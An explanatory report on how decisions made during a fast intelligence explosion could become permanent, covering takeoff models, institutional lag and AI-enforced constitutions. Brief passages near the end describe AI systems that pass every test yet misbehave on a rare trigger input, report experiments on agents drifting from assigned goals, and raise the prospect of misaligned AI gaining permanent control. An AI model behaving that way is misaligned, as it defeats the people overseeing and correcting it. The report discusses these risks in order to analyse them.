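# Path dependence of decisions made during a rapid intelligence explosion

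## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for a choice to last

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that the decisions governments and companies make during such a period could shape the world for centuries or far longer, because there would be little time to notice and correct mistakes. Social scientists call this kind of effect path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on which of several possible choices came first.

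Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from AGI to superintelligence. In this report, a fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes decades. Definitions elsewhere vary a good deal. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which most people would still find alarmingly fast.

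### How AI research could speed itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way to model this, in which capability, A, grows at a rate of k × A^r. Here k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how a gain in capability affects the speed of further gains. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and in the model A reaches infinity in a finite time.

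Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something would stop the process first. He thinks modellers have neglected one possible limit, the time it takes to complete one cycle of the loop. Superexponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten that time.

Many loops like this die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved Xerox's own engineers some trips to the library, which presumably helped them design the next copier, but the effect went no further. For the loop in AI research to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to produce at least a doubling of AI performance, many times in a row. Past gains in several areas of software suggest that it generally would. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at the research organisation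 Forethought, put the chance that better software alone could drive accelerating progress, with no additional hardware, at roughly even.

### A century in a decade

The same AI systems could also work on chips, materials, drugs and weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a technology explosion as a large and sustained rise in the overall rate of technological progress. Their benchmark is a hundred years of progress, measured at the last century's pace, within ten years. If one had begun in 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come late that year and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

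To estimate what this would take, they use a research production function, an equation from growth economics that relates research effort to technological progress. It includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress. The easy ideas are also found first, so the same effort produces less progress as technology advances.

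By economists' estimates of these two effects, going ten times faster requires research effort to jump about 21.5-fold at the outset, because of the duplication. Staying ten times faster then requires effort to grow 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, which brings the total increase to a little over 600-fold. If effort climbs smoothly, without the initial jump, it has to double about once a year, or grow roughly 1,000-fold over the decade.

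MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much more than that. In early 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and the hardware available for running finished models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. From these trends, they estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort takes on the AI growth rate. Even if AI growth then slowed severely, total effort would still grow faster than ever before.

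Their conservative case assumes such a slowdown, in which training runs stop growing when AI effort matches human effort and the software loop never gets going. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold over the following decade, which in the model is enough for over three hundred years of ordinary progress. (One passage of the paper puts the conservative rise at ten billion-fold, but the three-hundred-year figure is based on ten million.) In the aggressive case, research effort rises a hundred trillion-fold.

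The model extrapolates far beyond the period its values come from, when the world's research effort grew about 20-fold. The paper applies those values to ten-million-fold growth. In its basic form, the model also covers only thinking, and more thinking does not by itself produce more laboratories, drug trials or particle accelerators. The paper responds that fields such as mathematics and computer science need little equipment, that simulation can replace some experiments, and that almost unlimited thought could go into choosing which experiments to run. It also allows a further factor of ten for physical constraints, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, still well below the growth in its conservative case.

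A footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, weakens the case. Suppose researchers run short of tasks they can divide among themselves, so that adding more researchers helps less and less, and progress is limited by experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, against a benchmark of about 15%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They write that the case "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that the world does not agree to slow down. The argument seems to support a large acceleration more strongly than a tenfold one, which follows from fewer versions of the model.

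An industrial explosion could come next, meaning very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. Today machines need people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually brings little extra output. Without that limit, the industrial base could copy itself. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy examples, an automated factory takes two years to build another, three quarters of the factories are used only to build more factories, and the stock doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot does the job of a $50,000-a-year employee but works around the clock, so it pays for itself in under six months. Growth would start more slowly than these examples suggest, because people would have to help build the first generations of robots.

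### How fast, as of late 2026

AI already does some of the research that improves AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. By Anthropic's own figure, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the AI model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February.

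The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

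A doubled pace of research is far short of an intelligence explosion, which would require the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, and by as much. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nobody knows whether it will compound, so forecasts differ. Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

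Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about the software loop, or whether AI working with a fixed stock of chips could make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not rule this out, and both think a 20% chance is enough to need a plan.

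### What it means for a choice to last

Path dependence is common and often harmless. One firm may beat its rival in a market because of a lucky first year, yet both may be gone a generation later. The claims about an intelligence explosion are stronger, so they need stronger terms than "path dependence."

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by comparing uncertainty before and after a given time. A feature of the world is locked in at that time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Ord (2020) instead defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. But "impossible" is ambiguous, because it depends on who would make the change. If a ruler could change the laws but never will, or a population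 was designed not to want change, the future is as settled as if a physical barrier prevented change. The before-and-after test counts these cases as lock-in. It doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The other term is persistent path dependence, which William MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An effect has to meet three conditions:

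1. It could easily not have happened, had history gone another way.
2. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, on the assumption that this lifetime is long.
3. It changes how good we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

MacAskill's example shows the differences. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after someone builds superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Over the following centuries, the winner's constitution, ruling party and official beliefs may change many times, so no particular regime lasts. But each regime grows out of the one before, and the people who might have held power if the other country had won never do. This is still lock-in, because the founding event settled who would hold power and narrowed the set of likely futures.

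If the loser instead catches up after fifty years and the old balance returns, there was path dependence but it did not persist. If the winner stays on top forever but the two countries' futures would have been equally good in expectation, the winner's lead is locked in but MacAskill's last condition still fails. The claim therefore depends partly on judgements about value, and people who agree on every fact about how power lasts may disagree about whether a given choice matters.

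### Where the argument came from, and what it assumes

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry its modern form. It argued that a project far enough ahead in a fast takeoff might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and then decide how the future goes. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for the book in 2012 and 2013 and found them "pie-in-the-sky". For years he also doubted that the present is an unusually pivotal time. He has changed his mind on both, though he acknowledges that superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, do not share many of his present views.

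In 2021, Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he suggests that a lead of a few months in building AI that automates science could amount to a lead of several centuries in technology. He counted lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his earlier treatment of it hand-wavy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then examined lock-in in detail and concluded that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* widened the question from who wins to a long list of hard-to-reverse decisions that would have to be made in the same few years.

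Taken together, these works rest on four premises:

1. Technology and the balance of power change a great deal within months or a few years.
2. Correction, meaning noticing that an earlier choice was wrong and changing it while that is still possible, does not speed up nearly as much.
3. The means of making an arrangement permanent, such as AI that enforces a fixed constitution, arrive during the same period.
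4. Some of the people in a position to use those means do use them.

Mistakes made during an intelligence explosion are harder to undo if institutions lag behind research and the tools of entrenchment arrive during the explosion. If AI advice sped up parliaments and courts as much as laboratories, the period would be hectic but its mistakes would be fixable. If the tools of entrenchment arrived fifty years after the explosion, mistakes made during it would still be open to revision.

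The premise about what people will do has the least support. *AGI and Lock-in* argues almost entirely about what is feasible, and grants that hardly anyone may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Karnofsky replies that a society has to keep choosing to leave its options open, while a few years of the opposite policy might be enough to close them. MacAskill points to the long record of rulers who purged their rivals, and asks why someone who has secured power for ten years would decline another twenty. His overall judgement, which is not based on a calculation, is that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

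Four choices dominate the discussion: who controls the leading AI project, how countries and people divide the economic gains, who gets the resources of space, and what status law and custom give to digital minds, which are computer-based systems that have, or may have, experiences or interests that matter morally. These choices don't all depend equally on the premises. Control of the leading project lasts only if the group that seizes it wants to keep it, while MacAskill argues that the first division of star systems could last without anyone planning it, if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack.

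## How speed shortens the time for correcting a choice

People can revise any of these four choices if they notice a mistake and act on it early enough. But some decisions reinforce themselves. A company with an early lead in AI earns revenue, spends it on chips, and uses the chips to train better models, which earn it more revenue. Each round makes the lead harder to undo. Parliaments, courts and regulators can step in, but their procedures take months or years.

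Whether a correction arrives in time depends on both how fast the decision reinforces itself and how fast anyone can respond. Fast change is therefore not necessarily bad for correction in itself, as a simple model from probability theory shows.

### A model with red and blue balls

The Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely to come up next time. If the first ball is red, for example, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability two thirds.

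After many draws the share of red balls stops changing much, but it can settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, and before the first draw every final share is equally likely. With two draws, for example, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves one third for one of each. In general, after n draws, the number of red balls added is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n.

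Statisticians measure the spread of possible outcomes by their variance. The final share of red has a variance of 1/12, and the share after n draws has a variance of n/(12(n + 2)). At every stage the current share is also the best forecast of the final one, so its variance is the part of the final uncertainty that the draws so far have settled. Dividing the second figure by the first gives n/(n + 2). The first draw alone settles a third of the uncertainty and the first two settle half. (These are averages. Two draws of the same colour settle 55%, and one of each settles 40%.)

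Suppose someone reviews the urn after two years, the interval between elections to the US Congress. At one draw a year, 50% of the uncertainty is gone by the time of the review, compared with 91% at ten draws a year.

| Draws a year | Time until the review | Draws before the review | Average share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 years | 20 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 | 83% |
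| 10 | about 10 weeks | 2 | 50% |

Speed alone doesn't change where the process ends, since an urn with one draw a century has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as an urn with one draw a second. Speed changes only how much of the outcome chance has settled before anyone can respond, which depends on how fast the draws happen relative to how fast people respond. Ten draws a year with a review after ten weeks is no worse than one draw a year with a review after two years. People in a slow world who wait twenty years for their review also find 91% already settled.

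A late reviewer also has more to undo. Suppose the reviewer adds balls of the scarcer colour until there are equal numbers of red and blue. On average, this takes 1.3 balls after two draws and about 10.5 after twenty, or eight times as many.

The urn is a very simplified model, in which the odds of drawing red rise in exact proportion to the number of red balls. If doubling the number of red balls less than doubled those odds, the urn would drift back towards half and half however the first draws went, and early luck would not last at any speed. If it more than doubled the odds, one colour would end up with almost everything. Each draw also adds just one ball, while later events in an intelligence explosion may be far bigger than earlier ones. A draw that added a hundred balls would outweigh the first twenty draws, and arriving late would then be less of a disadvantage than the formula implies.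 The model also leaves out the possibility that a ruler may be able to shut out rivals for good, which could make arriving late a greater disadvantage. The percentages illustrate how the ratio works and are not forecasts.

### Why technology and institutions speed up by different amounts

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if every historical process ran ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up much more than human thinking, learning and negotiation. When they compress the century after 1925 into a decade, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to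 a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

They also illustrate the same asymmetry by imagining that technology advances at its historical pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The ratio is the same as before, but the problem is easier to see because nobody would expect people who are awake so little to govern well.

Ord adds that AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and the public's understanding of what is happening. This depends on which tasks AI helps with most, and it could be wrong in particular cases, for instance if AI proved unusually good at safety research.

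Ord's paper also gives a unit for the fast side of the ratio, the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. It differs enormously between loops. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Better methods of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, take months to produce a new model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. The quickest loops cover only a small part of AI research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. The other loops probably each have a minimum generation time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

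Suppose a new generation of models takes six months and a new law takes two years. The law then arrives four generations after the problem it addresses. If the generation time falls to one month, the law arrives 24 generations late. If each generation counts as one draw from the urn, the share settled by the time the law arrives rises from 67% to 92%. A minimum generation time would therefore also limit how many generations institutions can fall behind.

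Progress can also speed up because each generation brings a larger improvement, even if generations don't get shorter. A loop that doubles a system's capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two, but the second gives people half as many opportunities to examine what they have built. Ord warns that large jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The opportunity for correction therefore depends on both how many generations pass and how much changes in each. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. Legislators could then work out how many generations of AI would pass during their own procedures.

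Faster progress can shorten the time for correcting a choice even if growth does not curve upwards towards infinity. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of AI progress at the earlier pace every year.

### From noticing a mistake to enforcing a remedy

To correct a choice, people have to notice that it was wrong, agree on what to do instead, put the change into law, and enforce it. AI can help with all of these steps, but more with some than others.

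AI probably helps most with noticing that a choice needs correcting. It can read far more reports than any ministry, check claims and forecast consequences. But some evidence takes time to appear. For example, nobody can measure how a policy affects people's careers until they have had them. The signs can also be ambiguous. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the equation behind a feedback process, measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out that it will explode. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance looks modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun.

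Agreement depends on human minds and on other people's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that learn both sides' secrets, produce a deal and forget everything else, which would remove one common obstacle to treaties. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. So AI can change minds quickly, but they expect that people who know how persuasive it can be may become more stubborn, even when the arguments are good. New treaties take years to negotiate, and they doubt that superintelligence would make negotiations dramatically shorter. Delay also makes some agreements harder to reach, since a country that already knows it is winning has less reason to share power.

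Legislators can draft a bill quickly, but passing it takes longer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes how members of the US House of Representatives went from a discussion draft to a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks. The bill, introduced on July 23, 2026, would set up federal oversight of developers of the most advanced AI. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that neither this bill nor two rival proposals had become law.

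Small procedural rules also cause delays. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may explain part of the wait. Fifteen days matters little at the ordinary pace of technology, but at ten times that pace, technology would change as much in that time as it now does in five months.

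Americans elect a president on a fixed four-year schedule, so a takeoff that lasted one year would have about a three in four chance of containing no presidential election. Whoever held office at the start would usually still hold it at the end. Company boards can replace a chief executive at any time, but finding a successor often takes months. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore include the choice of leaders among the things people have to get right before a takeoff begins.

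Enforcement comes last and has delays of its own. Agencies have to hire staff, companies have to change their products, and courts have to give both sides time to prepare and then to appeal. AI can help inspectors and lawyers with their work, but defendants must still get their full notice period.

Legislators can make later corrections faster by delegating some of them in advance. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants independent verifiers to judge AI systems against real-world outcomes instead of fixed rules written by lawmakers. This requires only one law, which lawmakers can pass before they know exactly what will go wrong.

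Expiry dates are another device, but how well they work depends on the pace of change. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, that draft's transparency and audit requirements would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. This usefully forces a review, but at ten times the last century's pace, three years would contain thirty years of technological change. A review triggered by an agreed level of AI capability would come sooner if AI advanced faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose such a trigger to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, for example the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

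### A mathematics test and two laws

Recent events allow a rough comparison of the two speeds. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI. The original version had 50 exceptionally difficult problems, and the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). When Epoch released the test in July 2025, the best score was about 5% according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), or 6.3% according to Wolf (*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the release, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

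Epoch changed the test in between, correcting 12 problems and removing 7 after an audit in June 2026. These changes account for very little of the rise. All AI systems together had solved just three problems by the time of the release, so leaving out all 19 faulty ones would have put the starting score at about 10%.

Over the same months, the European Union postponed the duties its AI Act imposes on "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The duties for these systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect shortly before then delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI inside other regulated products, the date moved by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification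 regulation under Omnibus VII*. Each delay is about as long as the fourteen months AI took to go from failing nearly all of Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it.

A US proposal would create a similar gap between passing a law and applying it. Transformer reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed the act in December 2026, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

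This comparison is limited because a mathematics score doesn't measure how much power has changed hands or how many decisions have become hard to reverse, and a tenfold rise in scores doesn't mean that society is changing ten times as fast. The European dates also depend on more than how fast the EU can act. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay gives officials more time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses need to comply. It was also a political choice, part of a wider package to simplify digital rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* dates the proposal for the amendment to November 2025, and the Council of the EU gave final approval on June 29, 2026. The EU therefore took under eight months to postpone the duties, which is fairly quick for a change to its own law. These dates suggest that legislation can pass within months while its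 effects on companies still arrive years later.

### Would AI advisers speed up correction too?

The main objection to this argument is that the AI systems that speed up research would also speed up government. AI could analyse a problem, draft a bill and explain it to every legislator within a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal. Some mathematicians have already changed how they work very quickly. In *AI in math*, Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

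How much AI speeds up a correction depends on which steps take the time. Suppose a correction takes two years, one for analysis and drafting and one for waiting on elections, hearings and notice periods. If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, the correction still takes just over thirteen months. At ten draws a year, the urn is 85% settled by then, compared with 91% without AI's help. Even if analysis and drafting took no time at all, the figure would be 83%. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law, in which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

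The conclusion changes if waiting takes up a tenth of the two years instead of half. The same help from AI then cuts the process to about four and a half months, and the share settled falls to 66%. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the delay is fixed. Much of it can be shortened, because people wrote the rules on notice and transition periods and can change them. Legislatures have passed emergency laws within days. Election dates are harder to move, and no country can make another ratify a treaty.

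Still, many of these waits exist for a reason. A notice period gives opponents time to read a proposal and find its flaws, and an appeal gives a court a second chance to get the case right. A government that drops these waits can correct its mistakes sooner, but it will probably make more mistakes, and a few people will find it easier to push through a change that suits them. Robert Kennedy's remark about the 24-hour deadline applies to corrections as much as to the original decisions.

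The advice also has to reach decision-makers, and they have to use it. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Politicians often choose human advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance, and may choose AI advisers the same way. AI could also become able to disrupt public debate before it can help govern the disruption. Governments could fix several of these problems ahead of time, for example by changing procurement rules, so they are weaker evidence of a permanent limit than the fixed dates.

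People need time to understand what they are agreeing to. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports a prediction by Alexander Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, that mathematics may see fifty years of progress in two. He says there are already too few mathematicians to process the results that AI helps produce. A computer can check a formal proof even if nobody understands it, but no such check exists for advice on how to divide the income from AI or what rights to give a digital mind. Officials who cannot follow the reasoning have to trust it or wait. They could remove the human delay by letting the AI system decide, but that choice might also be hard to reverse.

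Correction could also keep up because people may react before the process starts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control while society barely resists. He argues that they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would hold it back. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because they think a bank will fail. Expectations about advanced AI could produce protests, coalitions and new policies well before the technology arrives, which in the urn model would amount to a review before the first draw.

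This seems right, since the European law and the American bills both came before any full intelligence explosion. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the reaction would be, and he expects it might cause serious social conflict, so it would not necessarily make things better. The reaction also helps only with choices that people can see coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would still have missed many of its major problems. People could begin correcting problems like those only after they appeared.

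## How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

A late correction can still work if someone remains who wants to make it and has the power to do so. In the past there has always eventually been such a person, because rulers die, their successors change course, armies switch sides, neighbours invade, and inventions upset existing arrangements. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. A group with a temporary hold on power could then keep it for good, or leave behind rules that nobody can repeal.

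### Why regimes and values have kept changing

When a ruler dies, the next one may have different ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Democracies change more gradually, as each generation of voters replaces the last. AI might end this turnover by helping researchers to cure ageing, or by taking over the work of government, since software doesn't age. But an analysis by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. Evidently, most dictators lose power some other way first, and death matters mainly for the few, such as Stalin and Mao, who outlast every other threat.

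Even the harshest ruler needs soldiers, police and officials, and many regimes have fallen when these people refused orders or joined a coup. If AI systems did their work and were certain to stay loyal, that danger would disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rulers would find it much easier to guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. Other citizens could still revolt, but the government would no longer depend on them.

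Foreign rivals have ended other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also force change without a war. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to fear or envy. Separate countries might also last indefinitely under defence dominance, when territory is much easier to hold than to take.

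New technology changes which values help a society succeed and which ideas spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented essentially everything it ever will. A reader commenting on MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* gives perhaps the simplest argument for lock-in. Much of the change in values and institutions comes from changes in technology, the economy and population, which will slow greatly once the intelligence explosion, the industrial explosion and the settlement of space are over. Values and institutions will then change more slowly too. This argument doesn't depend on a dictator or a plan, but it does assume that invention will run out, and nobody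 knows how much is left to invent.

Karnofsky adds that governments have never been able to monitor most of what happens in their own countries, and that droughts and shortages have upset many of their plans. Technology could change both. He also points out that most governments today don't want to freeze society, because they are trying to improve people's lives. If there were little left to improve, more of them might be willing to.

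### A constitution that AI enforces

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a government or alliance that dominated the world after AGI could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would have to specify what the constitution requires, store that specification safely, check that later AI systems still follow it, and enforce it against everyone else.

Written text is a poor way to specify goals for the distant future because it leaves out so much. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the goals in a mind instead. An AGI system could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders before it began its role. If it ever becomes possible to simulate a particular person's brain on a computer (whole-brain emulation), the founders could even store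 simulations of their own brains. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them about the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

This step assumes that the alignment problem has been solved, so that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend and can tell whether they have succeeded. Nobody can do this reliably today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution. Developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations and may learn to read its internal computations, which no government can do with its officials. They add that failure would probably not bring back ordinary politics, because if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI could end up in permanent control. That would also be lock-in,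 though the founders would not have intended it.

An AI judge with the right intentions could still misread its instructions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies ambiguity as a central obstacle to making AI follow rules written in ordinary language. Courts have conventions for reading unclear laws, and legislatures and agencies can rewrite rules that cause trouble, but current alignment methods have no equivalent of either. Early experiments with AI versions of both gave promising results, but they fall short of showing that a constitution could work for a million years.

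Storing the goals is the easiest step. Suppose three copies of a file sit in different places, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority vote among the copies gives the wrong value for a given bit is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. More efficient codes give the same protection with less storage. All of this assumes that the copies are far enough apart that one event can't damage most of them, and that nobody can deliberately destroy or alter most of them.

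Error correction protects the stored file, but a governing AI system has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns may alter its goals. Under the proposed remedy, the institution would load fresh copies of the original AGI for each important decision, tell them only what they need to know, and ask for a ruling. It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they still agreed. It could frequently reset AI systems with routine jobs to a tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the more experienced ones.

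It isn't always clear what counts as drift. If an AGI system changes its mind about what democracy requires after a century of new evidence, it may have drifted or learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving the system's original version a faithful summary of the newer version's reasoning and seeing whether the original objects. If the two versions can't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe but second-best option and keep its AI systems from considering the question in future. It could even halt philosophy or technological progress to prevent unfamiliar questions from arising.

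An AI system could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. To catch this, supervisors would have to watch for such inputs or read the system's intentions directly.

AI systems would handle enforcement by doing all the work the institution depends on, from policing to power generation. In the extreme version, a separate loyal AGI would watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone on Earth would cost $700 trillion, around seven times the world's output at the time. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a 300-fold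 fall would bring the cost below $300 per person a year.

They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. An already dominant institution might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or an army comparable to its own, and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space.

The constitution could leave decisions to voters rather than set up a dictatorship. The AGI system would then stop coups but let voters vote governments out. MacAskill adds that two countries could build a treaty into their AI systems if each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do.

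Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about storage and defence against disruption are solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, since it could stagnate. They think it is more likely than not that stability is possible for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations.

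### Whether today's AI keeps its goals

Experiments on existing AI models give some evidence about goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to stray from its assigned goal during long tasks under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model ran a simulated hedge fund and was told to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini strayed from its goal by more than minor fluctuations.

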